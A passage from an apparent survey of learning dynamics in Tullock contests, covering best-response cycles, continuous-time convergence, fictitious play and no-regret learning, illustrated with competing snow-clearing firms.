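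Ghosh and Goldberg's examples of non-convergence have larger cost ratios, and in them the weaker participant repeatedly drops out. One has a ratio of 10, for example costs of 1 for Firm 1 and 10 for its rival. Firm 1 begins with a token 90 grams, then moves to 1.6 tonnes and next to 11.8, which is above the 9 tonnes at which its rival drops out. With no competitor, Firm 1 returns to 90 grams and the cycle repeats. Ghosh and Goldberg find a cycle of this kind at a ratio of 6.25 for certain token amounts, some of them arbitrarily small, and above 6.25 for whole ranges of amounts.

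They also report that their simulations converged at every ratio below 6.25. That can't hold between 5.83 and 6.25, where contributions near the equilibrium move away from it, and the cycle at a ratio of 6 is a counterexample. Below 5.83, the slopes guarantee convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. The simulations suggest convergence from other starting points too, but Ghosh and Goldberg leave a proof for participants with nearly equal costs to future work.

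### Costs that rise with each unit

Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, extends the convergence result to equal participants with convex costs. Two participants again converge in a number of moves proportional to $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $n \geq 3$ participants, play converges in any order as long as everyone keeps getting turns, but the number of moves must grow at least as fast as $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log n$ whatever the order.

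There is usually no formula for the best response under convex costs, so the proof works with the participants' signed distances from the equilibrium. After an initial phase, each mover's new distance is minus some fraction of the sum of the others' distances. If the others are 0.8 tonnes above the equilibrium in total, the mover goes below it by less than 0.8 tonnes. The sum of all the distances then has the same sign as the others' sum and is no larger in size. Ghosh calls this process discounted-sum dynamics and proves that the distances shrink to zero even if an adversary picks the movers and the fractions, provided everyone keeps getting turns to move.

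With unequal participants, convex costs don't guarantee convergence. Ghosh constructs a cycle with strictly convex costs in which nobody's best response is ever zero. But costs that rise steeply enough do help, because each extra tonne becomes more expensive and so responses are weaker. Under quadratic costs, the same slope calculation gives a product of

$$-\frac{(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}{3+4\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

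which is never larger than a third in size. Two snow firms with quadratic costs therefore return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, however unequal they are.

### Moving part of the way

Best-response dynamics has each participant jump all the way to its target, even though the target will change as soon as somebody else moves. Real participants often can't jump. A Bitcoin miner buys machines over months, and a drug company changes its research effort by hiring and firing. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, study participants who all move continuously towards their current best responses, at a speed equal to the remaining distance:

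$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \mathrm{BR}_i - x_i .$$

They prove that this process always reaches the equilibrium, with any convex costs and any differences between participants. For each participant, take the payoff its best response would give and subtract the payoff it is getting now. Let $V$ be the sum of these possible gains. $V$ is zero only at the equilibrium, and Elkind and colleagues show that it falls at least as fast as

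$$V(t) \le V(0)\,e^{-t}.$$

After seven units of time, $V$ is less than a thousandth of its initial value. When Firm 1 faces the rival with a cost of 6, the contributions still circle the equilibrium but now spiral inwards.

Participants who move in steps can get the same benefit if the steps are small enough. Suppose everyone moves at the same time and covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to its best response. Near the equilibrium, two participants with cost ratio $\rho$ converge if

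$$\alpha < \frac{8\rho}{(1+\rho)^2}.$$

When two players adjust simultaneously, starting near the equilibrium, and their cost ratio is 10, each can move up to 66 per cent of the way to its best response in each round and still converge. At a ratio of 100, the limit is less than 8 per cent.

Having many participants has a similar effect when they move simultaneously, even if their costs are equal. For $n$ equal participants, the condition for convergence is $\alpha < 4/n$. If five equal snow firms each clear 0.2 tonnes less than the equilibrium amount of 7.2, and all jump to their best responses together, they overshoot by 0.3 tonnes and then undershoot by 0.45, because every firm corrects the same error at once. Puu (2008) credits Palander and Theocharis with the result that many competitors can destabilize a market, and Agiza and Ahmed with extending it to markets where customers spend a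 fixed sum, as the snow fund does.

Elkind and colleagues prove that no fixed step works for every contest, because the largest step that works shrinks as the number of participants or the cost ratio grows. If everyone must contribute some minimum amount, a small enough fixed step guarantees convergence. Without a minimum, it is not known whether such a step always exists.

Participants can also slow their adjustment by responding to the average of rivals' past contributions, a rule known as fictitious play. A participant's tenth contribution moves its average only a tenth of the way from the old average to the new contribution, so the averages move in ever smaller steps. Elkind and colleagues show that fictitious play converges when there is a minimum contribution.

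An argument for convergence with two participants goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978. If we add $k_2x_2 - R/2$ to Firm 1's payoff and $k_1x_1 - R/2$ to Firm 2's, the two payoffs always sum to zero, and best responses don't change because each added term depends only on the other firm's contribution. Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, at least when players choose from a finite list of contributions. The argument doesn't carry over to three participants.

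All these results assume that participants adjust at the same speed. Elkind and colleagues warn that contributions may fail to converge if relative speeds vary arbitrarily over time. They don't know what happens if some participants are always faster than others.

A participant could also follow a cruder rule and raise or lower its contribution a little, whichever increases its payoff. *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (2025) shows that this kind of rule reaches the unique equilibrium in a related family of contests if the steps are small enough, but the theorem it relies on doesn't specify how small. *Agentic Markets* (2025) gives a region from which two equal participants who follow their payoff gradients are certain to converge. In its example, each contributes 1/2 in equilibrium, and they converge from any starting point within a distance of 1/3 of the equilibrium.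 For the two equal snow firms, the corresponding distance is 7.5 tonnes. Participants who start outside the region may also converge.

### Learning by avoiding regret

The results so far each assume a particular rule of adjustment. Another approach is to assume only that each participant's regret falls to zero or below in the long run. Regret is the amount by which a participant's average payoff over past rounds falls short of what it would have averaged by repeating the best single contribution in every round, against the same rival contributions. Rules that meet this condition are called no-regret rules, and they include many simple learning rules.

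If everybody avoids regret, the record of past rounds comes to resemble a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of contributions. When contributions are drawn from it, no participant would earn more on average by committing to one fixed contribution before the draw, while the others still contributed the amounts drawn for them.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this definition, but many games also have other coarse correlated equilibria, in which participants coordinate. In those games, we can't predict where participants will end up just from knowing that they avoid regret. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) characterises the games that have only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Its motivation is the risk of collusion through a shared platform or AI agents that act for several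 competitors at once.

Suppose Firms 1 and 2, with costs of 1 and 2, let an intermediary halve their contributions to 10 and 5 tonnes. Their shares stay the same and their costs halve, so Firm 1's profit rises from 40 to 50 and Firm 2's from 10 to 20. But Firm 1 could opt out, clear its usual 20 tonnes against Firm 2's 5, and earn 52. Firm 2 could opt out, clear its usual 10 against Firm 1's 10, and earn 25. Since each firm would gain by opting out, the arrangement isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium.

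The same thing happens with any other arrangement between two participants. Compare what they earn in a given round with what each would have earned from its equilibrium contribution, and add up the two differences. Because the shares always sum to one, the total equals

$$\bigl[\pi_1(x_1, x_2^*) - \pi_1(x_1^*, x_2^*)\bigr] + \bigl[\pi_2(x_1^*, x_2) - \pi_2(x_1^*, x_2^*)\bigr].$$

Each bracket is the change in one participant's payoff when it alone leaves the equilibrium, so neither bracket can be positive. In the example, the brackets are −5 and −2, and the two firms together forgo 7. If each participant's equilibrium contribution is its unique best response, the total is negative in every round away from the equilibrium. At least one participant therefore has a reason to opt out of any arrangement that ever leaves the equilibrium.

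The proof holds for any division of a fixed prize between two participants, whatever their costs and valuations, provided that a strict pure equilibrium exists. That includes two equal participants with any exponent below 2. For three or more participants, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg confirm that the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique under plain proportional sharing with constant unit costs, however unequal those costs are. Earlier work had covered strictly convex costs.

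The general theorem for two participants doesn't extend to larger groups. For example, three equal firms with an exponent of 1.8 have three pure equilibria, so avoiding regret can't single one out. The theorem also doesn't cover contests without a pure equilibrium, such as one between two equal participants with an exponent above 2.

In the contests it covers, participants who avoid regret must play close to the equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. This holds for any cost ratio, even if participants use different rules. The cycles are consistent with this result because best-responding to a rival's last move doesn't prevent regret. In the cycle with a cost ratio of 6, Firm 1 earns about 63.8 on average over the four steps, but it would have earned 66.8 by clearing 11 tonnes every time. A firm that kept track of its regret would therefore eventually abandon the cycle.

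A participant can track its regret only if it can estimate what it would have earned from other contributions. This is hard in a raffle where it learns only whether it won. Elkind and colleagues list learning from such limited feedback as unexplored for these contests, and laboratory groups overspent most under this condition.

*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) compares learning rules for bidders who repeatedly buy shares of a resource, as in Kelly's rule for network capacity, and whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they receive. It proves that both no-regret learning and best-response dynamics converge under stated conditions. Its simulations compare best response with two gradual learning rules, and bidders converge fastest and earn the most over time when they all best-respond. When some bidders use one rule and the rest use another, the simulations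 suggest that bids may not settle at the equilibrium.
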